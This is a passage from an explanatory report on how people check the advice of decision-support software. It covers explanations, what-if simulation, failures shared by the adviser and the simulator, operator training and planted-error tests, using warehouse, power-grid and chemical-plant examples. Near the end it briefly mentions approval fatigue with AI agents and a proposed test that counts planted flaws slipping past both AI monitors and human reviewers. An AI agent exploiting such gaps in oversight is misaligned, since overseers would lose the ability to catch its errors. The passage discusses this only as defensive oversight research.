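A **counterfactual explanation** describes a similar situation in which the software would have chosen differently. In week 2 after the leak in the warehouse, 8 units are on the shelf and 26 are on order. The software recommends ordering 13, while the checker expected 16. Under the ordering rule, the software would have recommended 16 if only 20 units had been on order:

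order = 10 + ½ × (40 − 8 − 20) = 16

This explanation points the checker to the six extra units in the pipeline, which people tend to overlook. It could also help when the advice is wrong. After the supplier slows down, the shelf holds 10 units, 30 are on order and the software recommends ordering 10. It would have recommended 15 if only 20 had been on order. A checker who asks why 30 units are on order may discover that a delivery is late.

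No study has tested counterfactual explanations in a complex system with delayed feedback. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied them to learned policies only in simple settings, such as Atari games and small grid worlds.

### Understanding the software and rejecting its advice

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested a counterfactual explanation with 70 people recruited online. Participants watched recordings of a robot in a simple computer game failing to make coffee, or making it inefficiently, because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. They then had to choose from lists to identify what had changed, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. Everyone saw four snapshots from each recording. For 37 participants, each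 snapshot came with a picture of what the robot would have needed to see to choose the right action.

With the pictures, participants found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% without them. They took no longer and found the task less demanding. The explanation was less useful when the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, but it still raised the success rate from 3% to 27%.

People who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the robot, although it had performed badly in every recording. This would be a problem if the added trust made them check less. The experiment didn't test this, because participants diagnosed past failures and never had to accept or reject advice.

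Another common test asks people to predict what the software will do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. They also judged whether the explanations contained false statements, a known risk when a language model writes them. However, people who can predict a recommendation may still be unable to judge it. For example, a planner may know that the software will order 10 units without knowing that 10 is too few.

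Studies that measured how often people accepted wrong recommendations have often found no benefit from explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because checking the explanation usually took about as much effort as doing the task alone. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph. The explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, so checking it meant estimating the calories in every ingredient and adding them up.

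The researchers tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to find the one that led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so participants could spot the error by following it.

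In the first experiment, the highlighted route reduced how often people accepted wrong recommendations in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in small or medium ones. The largest mazes took a lot of effort to solve by hand, while following the highlighted route was still fairly easy. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so the explanation apparently has to save a lot of work before it changes what people do.

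The other experiments supported the same account. Explanations reduced wrong acceptance more when they were easier to check. A highlighted line, for example, takes less effort to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right", which people have to trace on the maze themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers. This could be a problem in systems with delayed feedback, because a planner whose mistake will show up in six weeks has less immediate reason to check carefully.

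A maze also differs from a warehouse because a checker can trace the whole route on the screen, but nobody can trace next month's deliveries that way. An explanation can therefore make checking easier only for the parts that a checker can verify now. For instance, it could show the delivery time the software assumes beside the actual times of the last few deliveries, which would probably help more than a well-written paragraph of reasons. In the typhoon experiment, the language model's reasons for ordering extra sounded sensible each day, and a checker would have had to add up the open orders to find the mistake.

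### Several options instead of one

GridOptions gives TenneT's operators several strategies to compare. Viebahn and colleagues call it an example of evaluative AI, software that presents evidence for and against a range of options instead of giving users one answer to accept or reject.

In their 2025 evaluation, they recorded operators using the tool and divided the process into 20 steps. The operator first decides to study the next day's congestion, then opens the tool and chooses the day and version of the data. A summary table shows the default strategy, which serves as the baseline. The operator looks for hours with congestion and opens a second table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.

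The operator adds the proposed strategies to the summary table only after deciding that the grid needs a remedy. The operator then picks the most promising strategy and opens the same detailed table for it, to see how it affects each line. Finally, the operator opens a drawing of the substation that shows which switches to change. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching.

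The operator thus examines the problem before seeing any solution, and can check whether a strategy removes the overloads found earlier or merely moves them to another line. Comparing strategies also lets operators use knowledge the software lacks. Suppose one strategy needs two switching actions and loads the busiest line to 98% of its limit, while another needs six and loads it to 85%. An operator who thinks the solar forecast is too low might allow for 5% more power on that line. The line would then reach about 103% of its limit under the first strategy and 89% under the second, so the extra switching may be worthwhile. But comparing strategies won't reveal an error in the data file, because all the strategies depend on it.

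All eight senior operators who used the tool took part in the evaluation in TenneT's control room. Each worked through 11 small tasks, and the researchers recorded whether the operator needed help. Four operators completed all the tasks without difficulty, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task. Three operators then used the tool freely and rated its usability and the workload.

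| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload | 3 | 0 |

Task success measured whether operators could navigate the tool, not whether they chose a good strategy. The usability and workload scores are probably too favorable, because the researchers picked two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first part. The trust score comes from a group that had little experience with AI and was neutral about relying on it. Since every strategy in the test was sound, the test did not measure how often operators would catch a poor one, which Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing next.

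TenneT's researchers also want operators to be able to query GridOptions. At present, information flows only from the tool to the operator. Koster and colleagues designed workflows in which the operator fixes part of a plan, such as the arrangement of one substation, and has the software optimise the rest. When weather forecasts disagree, the operator could have the software find strategies for one forecast and test them on the other. After the operator adopts a set of plans, the software would keep recalculating with new forecasts and alert the operator if the plans stopped working. Operators have not yet tested these designs, and the researchers foresee difficulty keeping track of all the results.

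### Simulating a recommendation before acting

Testing a strategy on a second forecast is a form of **what-if simulation**, which means running a model of the system forward to see what a proposed action would do. Companies increasingly do this with a **digital twin**, a computer model of particular equipment and its current state. Unlike a predictor display, which continuously shows where the system is heading, a what-if simulation tests one proposed action.

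*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a digital twin of four robot lines that sort surgical instruments. The operator types a request, such as a minimum output for line 1. The language model turns the request into a structured specification, and the system generates three candidate strategies. The twin simulates each one, and the system discards those that break a fixed requirement. It ranks the rest by how well they meet the output target and shows the operator the best one with the evidence. The operator can accept it, revise the request or cancel.

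Simulation stopped some unsuitable plans. None of the three candidates met a request for every line to process at least 120 instruments an hour, and the system prompted for a revised request. When asked for at least 90 an hour on line 1, the system found a strategy that reached 91.6. It also paused when the simulation evidence was incomplete.

The complete process was less reliable. Only three of ten requests that required a strategy went through without manual correction. The system behaved as expected in 18 of 28 test cases, which also included questions and deliberately invalid requests. The researchers acted as the operator and later judged the results themselves, so the study doesn't show how plant staff would use the evidence.

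A simulation took 164 seconds on average, or about two minutes when nothing went wrong. The whole process, including record keeping, averaged ten minutes. An operator who wants a simulation therefore has to act earlier. In the earlier example of a line that overheats at 14:00 and a switching action that takes five minutes, the operator could wait until 13:55. With ten minutes for the simulation process and five to read the results, the operator has to request it by 13:40. A planner who places one order a week can easily spare the time. Slow systems therefore suit what-if simulation well, although the model has to predict further ahead, which makes errors more likely.

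### When the adviser and the simulator share an error

A simulation can support a bad recommendation if the software that made the recommendation relies on the same mistaken assumption. Take the slow supplier again, with 10 units on the shelf, 30 on order and a recommendation to order the usual 10. A simulator that also assumes deliveries take three weeks instead of four treats the late delivery as due any day. It predicts that 20 units will arrive next week:

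stock next week = 10 + 20 − 10 = 20

The simulation predicts a stock of 20, so the shelf seems about to recover, but only 10 units arrive and the stock stays at 10. If nobody corrects the delivery time, the following week brings the same prediction and the same result.

Ko and Lin warn that false evidence can pass several checks if they all use the same biased simulation. They recommend calibrating the simulation against independent measurements of real equipment, such as where the robots actually place the instruments.

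Their test also produced a different kind of shared error. One request was to sort everything except scissors first. The language model turned this into a first-come, first-served rule, and the twin simulated that rule correctly and reported that the line had followed its priority rule perfectly. The system later rejected the plan because its output was too low, a problem unrelated to the mistake. To catch such errors, Ko and Lin propose comparing the original request directly with the specification sent to the simulator. All 12 specifications they checked for format were valid, but 13 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning failed.

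An independent model would reveal some of these errors by producing different predictions. In the warehouse, it could estimate the delivery time from the dates on recent delivery notes. It would then predict a stock of 10 next week instead of 20, which would give the checker a reason to investigate. A second program that uses the same outdated setting would not reveal this error, even if its calculations were very different.

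The gain depends on how many errors the two models share. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are bad, and 6 of these result from an assumption that the simulator shares. The simulator detects none of those 6 but 80% of the others:

bad recommendations missed = 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8

A second model that shared none of the first model's errors and detected 80% of the 10 bad recommendations would miss only 2. But if it also wrongly objected to 10% of the 90 good ones, the checker would see 9 false objections and 8 correct ones. A disagreement shows only that at least one model is wrong, so the checker still needs evidence from outside both models, such as a phone call to the supplier.

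### The formaldehyde plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI recommender for a simulated formaldehyde plant that included a partial version of this safeguard. One model, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physics, identified the fault and gave a range of suitable settings. A second model, trained by trial and error, then proposed an exact setting. If that setting fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range.

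*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air from a simulated control room. The researchers divided them into four equal groups. The first had unsorted alarms and procedures on paper. The second had the alarms sorted by priority, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI that warned of faults early, described the possible consequences, and listed only the steps that fitted the current situation.

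Everyone dealt with three faults. In the first, an automatic pressure control failed and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a tank by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed. The backup started slowly, so the operator also had to reduce the power of a pump to keep the pressure from dropping too far. In the third, a cooling fault set off many alarms, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague could repair the fault on site.

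The table gives the main significant differences between each group and the one before it.

| Support added | Pressure control fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures, but less accurate settings |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response | Fewer very good and fewer poor results | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
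| AI recommender | Faster recovery, fewer alarms | Faster recovery, more accurate settings, milder consequences | More alarms acknowledged |

The AI clearly helped with the two simpler faults. It made almost no difference during the alarm flood, where operators arguably needed help most. Sorting the alarms seemed to reduce failures during the flood, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between each pair of groups, so a few of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Adding the AI mainly helped people recover faster, and did not significantly change the number of outright failures in any scenario.

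Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at 47 people, apparently from the same experiment, who had on-screen procedures, some with the AI and some without it. Those with the AI acted faster and more accurately, but the overall consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The group with the AI reported a lower workload and scored lower on questionnaires about how well they understood the situation, although the paper's abstract describes their awareness as better.

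Eye tracking showed that some people followed only the AI, some used only the written procedures, and some compared the two. Among six people the researchers examined individually, one who compared the two took longer to recover and had worse consequences than one who followed the AI. This is weak evidence against checking because it concerns only two people, and because the researchers treated the AI's settings as the best possible ones, so someone who checked them could lose time but had no error to find. The plant was also simulated, so the experiment couldn't show whether the AI's two models would catch errors caused by differences between a simulator and real equipment.

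Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, found that many participants preferred the written procedures to the AI's advice, and that some turned to the AI only when they ran out of time. Both sources gave similar steps, but the AI's version was shorter. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted, and then stopped using the AI. Explaining why the AI had left out a step might have prevented some of these wrong rejections.

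Some procedures also required operators to wait after an action but didn't specify how long. Participants were tempted to act again immediately. When they couldn't tell whether an action was working, they often abandoned the recommended steps and tried others, some of them wrong. Amazu and colleagues recommend giving exact waiting times and confirming the effect of each action.

The same advice would help with the tank whose drain valve takes an hour to respond. At the end of the first hour, when the level is 56, the software could recommend opening the drain to 8 units an hour and predict that the level will rise to 60 before it stops rising. The operator would then know not to open the drain further just because the level is still rising. If the level passed 60, the operator would know that the prediction was wrong.

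Amazu and colleagues also suggest hiding the AI's advice until the operator asks for it, so that operators use their own judgement first, but their experiment didn't test this. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of similar measures, such as making people wait before they saw an explanation. The measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people also followed correct advice less often.

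## Training people to check

Explanations and simulations only help a checker who knows what to look for. Training can have three aims: understanding the system, knowing how the adviser fails, and keeping the skill to act without it. After the leak in the warehouse, for example, the planner needs to understand why orders should shrink while the shelf is still nearly empty, know that the software relies on a stored delivery time that can go out of date, and be able to work out an order by hand if the software stops working. Training that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others.

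### Teaching the stock-flow rule

The simplest approach is to get people to think harder. *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?* (Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan, 2015) tested the idea that people fail the department store task because they rely on quick intuition. In an experiment with 400 people, answering an analytical question just before the task improved people's answers only marginally. Rewards for correct answers had not helped on the first attempt, so people who fail probably need a method more than they need to try harder.

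Comparing examples might teach people a way to check. In *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, Gonzalez and Wong (2011) gave 63 people two practice problems, one about a bank account and one about a water tank. Participants followed step-by-step instructions to find when more was flowing in than out. They then drew the stock, wrote down what the two problems had in common, and did the department store task.

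Some people practised on problems in which the stock rose and then fell, as it does in the store. This helped only when the practice graphs also looked like the store's. With similar-looking graphs, 75% of these people found the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 39% of people whose practice problems had a different pattern. With different-looking graphs, the figures were 50% and 46%. The successful practice problems were nearly identical to the test, so people may have recognised the graph without learning the principle.

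In a second experiment with 83 people, practising on the store's pattern rather than other patterns made no overall difference. It seemed to help those who had drawn a stock wrongly during practice. In this group, 8 of the 12 people who practised on the store's pattern found the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 3 of the 13 who practised on other patterns, but these numbers are very small.

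Courses have had clearer effects. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested 167 students in the ninth class of an introductory course at MIT. Two earlier classes and one assignment had dealt specifically with stocks and flows. On Cronin and colleagues' drawing task, 25% got the shape wrong, compared with 46% of the previous year's students, who did it on the first day of the course. The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow fell from 33% to 13%. But when the inflow followed a curve, 41% of the trained students still failed.

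Most of these students had also played the beer game about a year earlier, but this made no difference to their results, so experiencing one dramatic overshoot apparently doesn't teach people the rule behind it.

Sterman compared two classes, although their backgrounds were similar. He also found mixed results in earlier trials. In one, by Pala and Vennix, students did significantly worse on a manufacturing problem after a semester of system dynamics than before it.

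*Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (Choudhary, Rao and Dutt, 2023) had a stronger design. Ninety students at an Indian technical university applied for a modelling course, and a computer randomly admitted 45. Before the course, about a fifth of each group could identify the minute when the most people were in the store. The admitted students then had 42 hours of teaching over five months, including lab work with simulation software. Across eight drawing problems, 64% of their answers were correct, compared with 27% for the students who weren't admitted.

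The gap grew during the course. On the four problems set halfway through, students who took the course averaged about 48% and those who didn't averaged about 30%. On the four at the end, the averages were about 80% and 24%. The later problems were different, which may explain part of the change, and the students who didn't take the course may not have tried as hard. Even so, this is the best evidence that teaching reduces stock-flow failure, because students were selected for the course at random. But all the problems were about people entering and leaving a store, so they don't show whether a trained student would recognise the same rule in a chemical plant.

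### Practising in a microworld

A microworld lets people see within minutes effects that would take months or decades in reality. In Kumar and Dutt (2018), *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, players set the amounts of carbon dioxide that enter and leave the atmosphere, trying to make the concentration follow a given curve. Each decision moves the simulation forward five years, so a century takes 20 decisions.

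In the first experiment, 50 students played two rounds of the game and another 50 played Tetris. Everyone then took a paper test in which they drew the inflow and outflow that would produce a given stock. Some players had practised controlling blood glucose and room temperature before a test about the climate. Others had practised on a rising concentration before a test with a falling one. The table shows how many people made each error on these unfamiliar problems.

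| What was new in the test | Error | After Tetris | After the microworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story | Inflow copied the shape of the stock | 92% | 44% |
| The story | Flows didn't balance as the stock required | 88% | 24% |
| The curve | Inflow copied the shape of the stock | 76% | 32% |
| The curve | Flows didn't balance as the stock required | 76% | 40% |

Practice therefore carried over to a new story and a new curve, which the analogy exercises had mostly failed to achieve. But the students took the test immediately after practising, and it used the same kind of graph. In a second experiment, students who had practised for one round on a more complicated curve copied the stock's shape about as often as students who hadn't practised. Kumar and Dutt suggest that the complicated curve overloaded their working memory, which is a reason to start training with simple cases.

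Simulations can also be part of ordinary coursework. *What Can Students Learn from Simple Simulations about Accumulations?* (Stave, 2012) reports that students whose homework included simulations did better on some measures of understanding than students with standard homework, although the two groups may not have been fully comparable.

It is much less certain that such practice improves decisions at work. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of people who built models or used existing ones. Eight of the studies, all done in a laboratory, measured how well people made decisions. Most of the 32 studies tested people within minutes or hours of the training, so they couldn't show whether the learning lasted.

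O'Neill and colleagues also warn that a better score doesn't prove better understanding, because players may have learned only how to play the game, as Paich and Sterman's students seem to have done. A trainer can make this less likely by changing the delivery time, sales and starting stock between rounds, so players can't memorise a good order. The review also found that what people learn from a simulator depends heavily on guidance, such as a debriefing that connects the results to the structure of the system.

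Trainees may not need to understand the whole system. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Gary and Wood in which people with an accurate mental model of the key dynamics made better decisions, even if they didn't fully understand the rest. For the planner, the key dynamics would include the delivery delay and the goods already on order.

### A tutor that corrects how people plan

Even in a simulator, a bad method can produce a good result. An automated tutor can respond to the method before any outcome arrives. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built such a tutor for a game in which players moved a spider three steps through a web to collect money.

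Each location held a hidden gain or loss, and players could pay $1 to look at it before moving. The gain or loss was at most $4 at the first step, $8 at the second and $48 at the third. The best strategy was to look at the final locations first and, after finding a gain of $48, go there without looking at anything else. Many people began with the nearest locations instead.

Since players had to click on a location to see its value, the program could follow how they planned. It had already calculated the value of every possible click, taking into account the cost of looking and the money a player could expect to collect in the end. It then scored each click:

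loss = value of the best available click − value of the player's click

After a poor click, the player had to wait for a moment while the tutor highlighted a better one. Other players practised without feedback or were told only whether they had moved in the right direction. The table shows the players' scores in later tests without the tutor. A score of 0 equals choosing a route at random, and 100 is the best possible result or a close estimate of it. Different people took part in each test.

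| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves only | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Five-step flight planning | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Flight planning a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Finding cheap hotels for a road trip | 52 | 49 | 44 |

The tutor's benefit lasted at least a day and carried over to a larger problem. The benefit was much smaller for the road trip, which looked quite different from the game. There, the tutor's advantage over feedback on moves could be due to chance. Another experiment showed that the waiting penalty and the highlighted click worked only together.

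A similar tutor for the warehouse could respond as soon as a planner approved an order without opening the list of goods on order. The planner wouldn't have to wait weeks for a surplus to learn that the check was incomplete. However, the designers would first have to work out which checks are worth making. The tutor would also record only clicks, so it couldn't detect when a planner opened the list without taking it in, as some people did with the right readings in the life-support experiments.

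People can also apply a taught strategy too widely. Callaway and colleagues found that players kept using one in a game where it wasn't especially useful, and they say this problem needs solving before anyone deploys such tutors. A planner who has learned always to look at open orders first might overlook an outdated delivery time. Callaway and colleagues describe follow-up work on making descriptions of the strategies easy to understand, which might help people see when a strategy applies.

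### Rehearsing the software's failures

Planners can learn what a good order looks like by understanding the warehouse, but not where the software tends to go wrong. They can learn that from a failure during training. In the large life-support experiment, wrong acceptance was 20.4% without an earlier failure and 4.5% with one.

What people learn seems to depend on the kind of failure they see. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on the same life-support simulation and analysed the results of 23. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, half the students also saw the aid miss two of ten faults, so that no alarm came on, while the other half saw it work perfectly.

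Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes. Between alarms, the students who had seen missed faults opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only heard a warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80% of the second. By the second missed fault, the figures were 18% and 22%, so most of the second group had learned to check the aid after a single failure during the test.

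But the training did not improve how students checked the diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, and when the aid finally gave a wrong one, 74% of students followed it, split almost evenly between the two groups. Students who caught the error had checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 89% of the necessary readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

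An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't make them watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. The samples were small, but judging from both experiments, people seem to learn which function of the aid is unreliable and go on trusting the rest.

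This may help explain why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency. People who practice with an aid that always works see no failures to learn from, and people who practice with one kind of failure don't rehearse the others. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend rehearsing failures of every function of the aid. For ordering software, these rehearsals could include the following.

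| What the software does | Failure to rehearse | What would reveal it before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of late deliveries | No warning when a delivery is overdue | Due dates of open orders |
| Estimates demand | Treats low sales during a stockout as low demand | Days when the shelf was empty |
| Recommends an order | Leaves out goods already on order | Total of stock and open orders |
| Passes on the order | Records zero when it produced no answer | Error messages |

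Each of these failures leaves evidence that the planner can find at the time. Rehearsing a failure that nobody could have detected would teach only general distrust. If there isn't time to rehearse everything, training should probably start with the software's failures that people also make, such as overlooking goods on order, because an untrained checker is least likely to notice them.

Trainers can also use classifications of automation errors to design scenarios. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed one based on the visible symptoms of design problems, partly for this purpose. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) adds a classification based on whether people are working from skill, rules or knowledge. The distinction matters for rehearsal because a planner who follows a rule such as "check the open orders" may not know what to do when the failure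 requires working out how deliveries behave.

Training should also include good advice that looks wrong. If every surprising recommendation in the simulator were a mistake, planners might learn to reject surprising recommendations. Failures also have to be more frequent in training than at work. If software makes one bad recommendation in 100 and a planner receives one recommendation a week, the planner will see a bad one about every two years on average. Trainers should tell planners about this difference so that they don't expect the simulator's failure rate at work.

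### Keeping the skill to work without advice

A planner who notices that the software has failed still has to place an order. Manzey and colleagues studied how people managed when they had to return to working by hand. Problems appeared among those who had used the version of the life-support aid that carried out the repairs. The experiment was short, so it can't show how far skills decline over years, but it suggests an advantage in leaving some of the work to people, as TenneT does by having operators do the switching themselves.

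More automation improves routine performance but makes people's performance drop further when the automation fails. Human factors researchers compare this pattern to a lumberjack felling trees, because taller trees fall harder.

The Tilburg game showed that using a capable adviser doesn't necessarily teach the skill, so new staff may never acquire it. A company whose experienced planners learned to order by hand could lose the skill when they retire, even if their own abilities never faded.

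Grid operators already use simulators to practise unusual situations. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes courses in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, where operators can earn credit towards certification. In earlier exercises with four utilities, a trainer regularly asked operators what had changed, what condition the grid was in and what they expected to happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. These ratings missed part of the operators' thinking, because operators moved quickly from assessing the situation to planning a response and considering what might disrupt the plan.

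A newer 12-hour course therefore teaches critical thinking. Operators first do an exercise without guidance, so the trainers can see how they work before the teaching starts. They then practise assessing a situation, drawing conclusions and choosing an action, and discuss each exercise afterwards. Finally, several operators work on a case study together. Among other things, the trainers check whether operators can identify the assumptions behind their conclusions.

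The researchers also plan to record which displays operators open after an event, such as a generator disconnecting, and compare them with the best sequence:

content accuracy = steps in both ÷ (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

If the best sequence has five displays and an operator opens four of them plus one unnecessary display, the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. A second score measures whether the operator opened the shared displays in the right order. Fallon presents the course as current work, so we know what trainers are trying but not yet how well it works.

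The laboratory also offers training in AI for people without a technical background. In one exercise, trainees sort examples that a model has classified correctly and incorrectly, and note how they differ. This mainly serves the second aim, since it shows people the mistakes made by the tool they will use. The simulator exercises serve the third aim better, because operators have to find the problem and choose a response themselves.

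A planner could get similar practice by occasionally working out an order before looking at the software's recommendation. This carries little risk, because the planner can still use the software's figure. But agreement with the software is a poor test of skill if the software is wrong. The real result arrives weeks later, while a simulator can show the result straight away.

### A sample session

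A training session based on the warehouse example can serve all three aims. Nobody has tested this session, but each part draws on the results above.

As before, the warehouse sells 10 units a week, has a target of 20 on the shelf, and normally has another 20 on order. The first two rounds begin two weeks after the leak. A colleague has ordered 16 units in each of those weeks, so replacements for the 12 lost units are already on their way. In the third round, there has been no leak, but the supplier now takes four weeks to deliver instead of three, and nobody has told the planner.

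| Round | On the shelf | On order | Hidden fault | Recommended order | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | None | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | The software ignores goods on order | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | The software uses the old delivery time | 10 | 15 |

The trainee begins each round without advice. They open whatever figures they want, write down an order and predict the stock for the next few weeks. In the first two rounds, the stock will be 14 next week and 20 the week after, whatever the trainee orders now, because a new order takes three weeks to arrive. A prediction that today's order will fill the shelf next week shows that the trainee has misunderstood the delay.

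The simulator then shows the recommendation. The trainee accepts, changes or rejects it, and writes down the fact that decided it. If they decide without opening the information they needed, the simulator makes them wait a few seconds and points to it. The needed information is the list of open orders in the first two rounds and the dates of recent deliveries in the third, so the trainee can't succeed by always opening the same list.

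The simulator then runs the following weeks in a few seconds. In the first round, a trainee who distrusts the advice and orders 16 sees the stock climb to 26. In the second, a trainee who keeps accepting the software's orders sees the stock reach 29. The shelf looked the same in both rounds, yet neither always accepting nor always rejecting the advice would have been right both times.

In the third round, accepting the software's orders leaves the stock at 10 indefinitely. With a four-week delivery time, 30 units should normally be on order, so stock and orders should add up to 50:

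order = 10 + ½ × (50 − 10 − 30) = 15

Even the right order has no visible effect for four weeks. If the planner keeps using the corrected rule, the stock then rises to 15, and to 17.5 a week later. Seeing this in advance could stop a planner from ordering more and more during the wait.

Finally, the trainee traces the result back to its cause:

week of the order = week the goods arrive − delivery time

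In the second round, the surplus begins in week 6, so it came from the order in week 3. The trainee finds that order and explains to the trainer which figure would have revealed the mistake. In the third round, counting back three weeks leads to the wrong order, which is another clue that the delivery time has changed. The trainer should also ask for the reasoning behind correct decisions, because someone who rejected the 16 units because "the software always orders too much" got a good result in the second round but would reject good advice elsewhere.

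A full session might have ten rounds in random order, with faulty advice in two or three and no advice in another two. A month later, the trainer could replace the warehouse with the tank whose drain valve takes an hour to respond. A trainee who has learned the principle will compare the inflow with the outflow and allow for changes already under way, while one who has only memorised the warehouse exercise will probably watch only the gauge.

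## Measuring whether the checking works

Once planners have finished training, the company needs to know how often they catch bad recommendations in everyday work. It probably already has approval rates, trust scores and usability scores, but none of these measures whether planners stop bad recommendations.

### What the usual scores leave out

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. One checker rejects 125 recommendations, including 30 of the wrong ones. Another rejects 125 at random, including only about 6 of the wrong ones. Both approve 87.5% of the recommendations, so the company can't tell which checker is better without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

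If a checker approves almost everything, the software may be very good or the checker may have stopped reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. After an agent has asked for permission many times, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

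Frequent rejections aren't necessarily a good sign either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining the reasons for rejections, the time people spend on reviews, and individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people should give reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for disagreeing, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements. When a reviewer misses an error, they agree with the software, so an audit of rejections alone would never find it.

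Trust scores measure what people think of the software. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tries out a way to test grid operators who use a neural network's advice on equipment failures. After each trial, the operator rates statements about the tool from 1 to 5. The researchers point out that these ratings show how reliable and accurate the tool seems, which may differ from how well it works. Usability scores have a similar limit. GridOptions scored 91.7 out of 100 in a test that contained no bad strategies to catch.

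### Planting errors in a simulator

A company can measure detection directly by planting errors in a simulator and counting how many the checker catches. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes such a procedure for checking AI judgements in science, and the same procedure would suit a warehouse. The tester works out the right order independently and keeps a verified copy of the scenario. They then change one thing, such as the delivery time stored in the software, and record the checker's decision, evidence and time. The procedure also compares results under neutral instructions with results when people are told to look for errors. If people catch many more errors when told to look, they have the skill but don't normally use it.

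Errors are harder to define on a power grid, because operators can often solve the same problem in several ways. Wenskovitch and colleagues therefore measure how far the grid is outside its operating limits, how much the operator changed, and how long the operator took, instead of comparing the operator's plan with a single correct answer. A tester could use the first two measures to choose planted errors that are clearly worse than the alternatives.

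Some planted errors should cause harm only later. The examples below come from the tank, warehouse and pump described earlier.

| Planted error | What would reveal it at the time | When the harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the drain alone as the tank nears its alarm level | Inflow and outflow | Within an hour |
| Orders too much because it ignores goods on order | Total of stock and open orders | Three weeks later |
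| Orders too little because it uses an old delivery time | Dates of recent deliveries | Four weeks later |
| Postpones maintenance on a worn pump | The pump's expected life | Up to ten weeks later |

The tester should report the results for quick and slow errors separately. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations cause harm within hours and 25 cause it weeks later. A checker who catches 22 of the quick errors and 8 of the slow ones catches 60% overall but only 32% of the slow ones.

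The simulator has to keep running after the last decision until every error has had its effect. Unlike a trainer, the tester should hide those effects until the test ends, because checkers wouldn't have that information on the job and could use it to spot later errors.

People may also notice an error without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They often recognised that the AI's ratings were wrong but rarely revised their own. A tester should therefore record the checker's final decision as well as any doubts they express.

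The checker also has to find the error in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test for companies whose AI agents work under the supervision of both AI monitors and people. It would count the planted flaws that get past both, and measure the time from an agent's action to a human correction:

response time = action to flag + flag to review + review to correction

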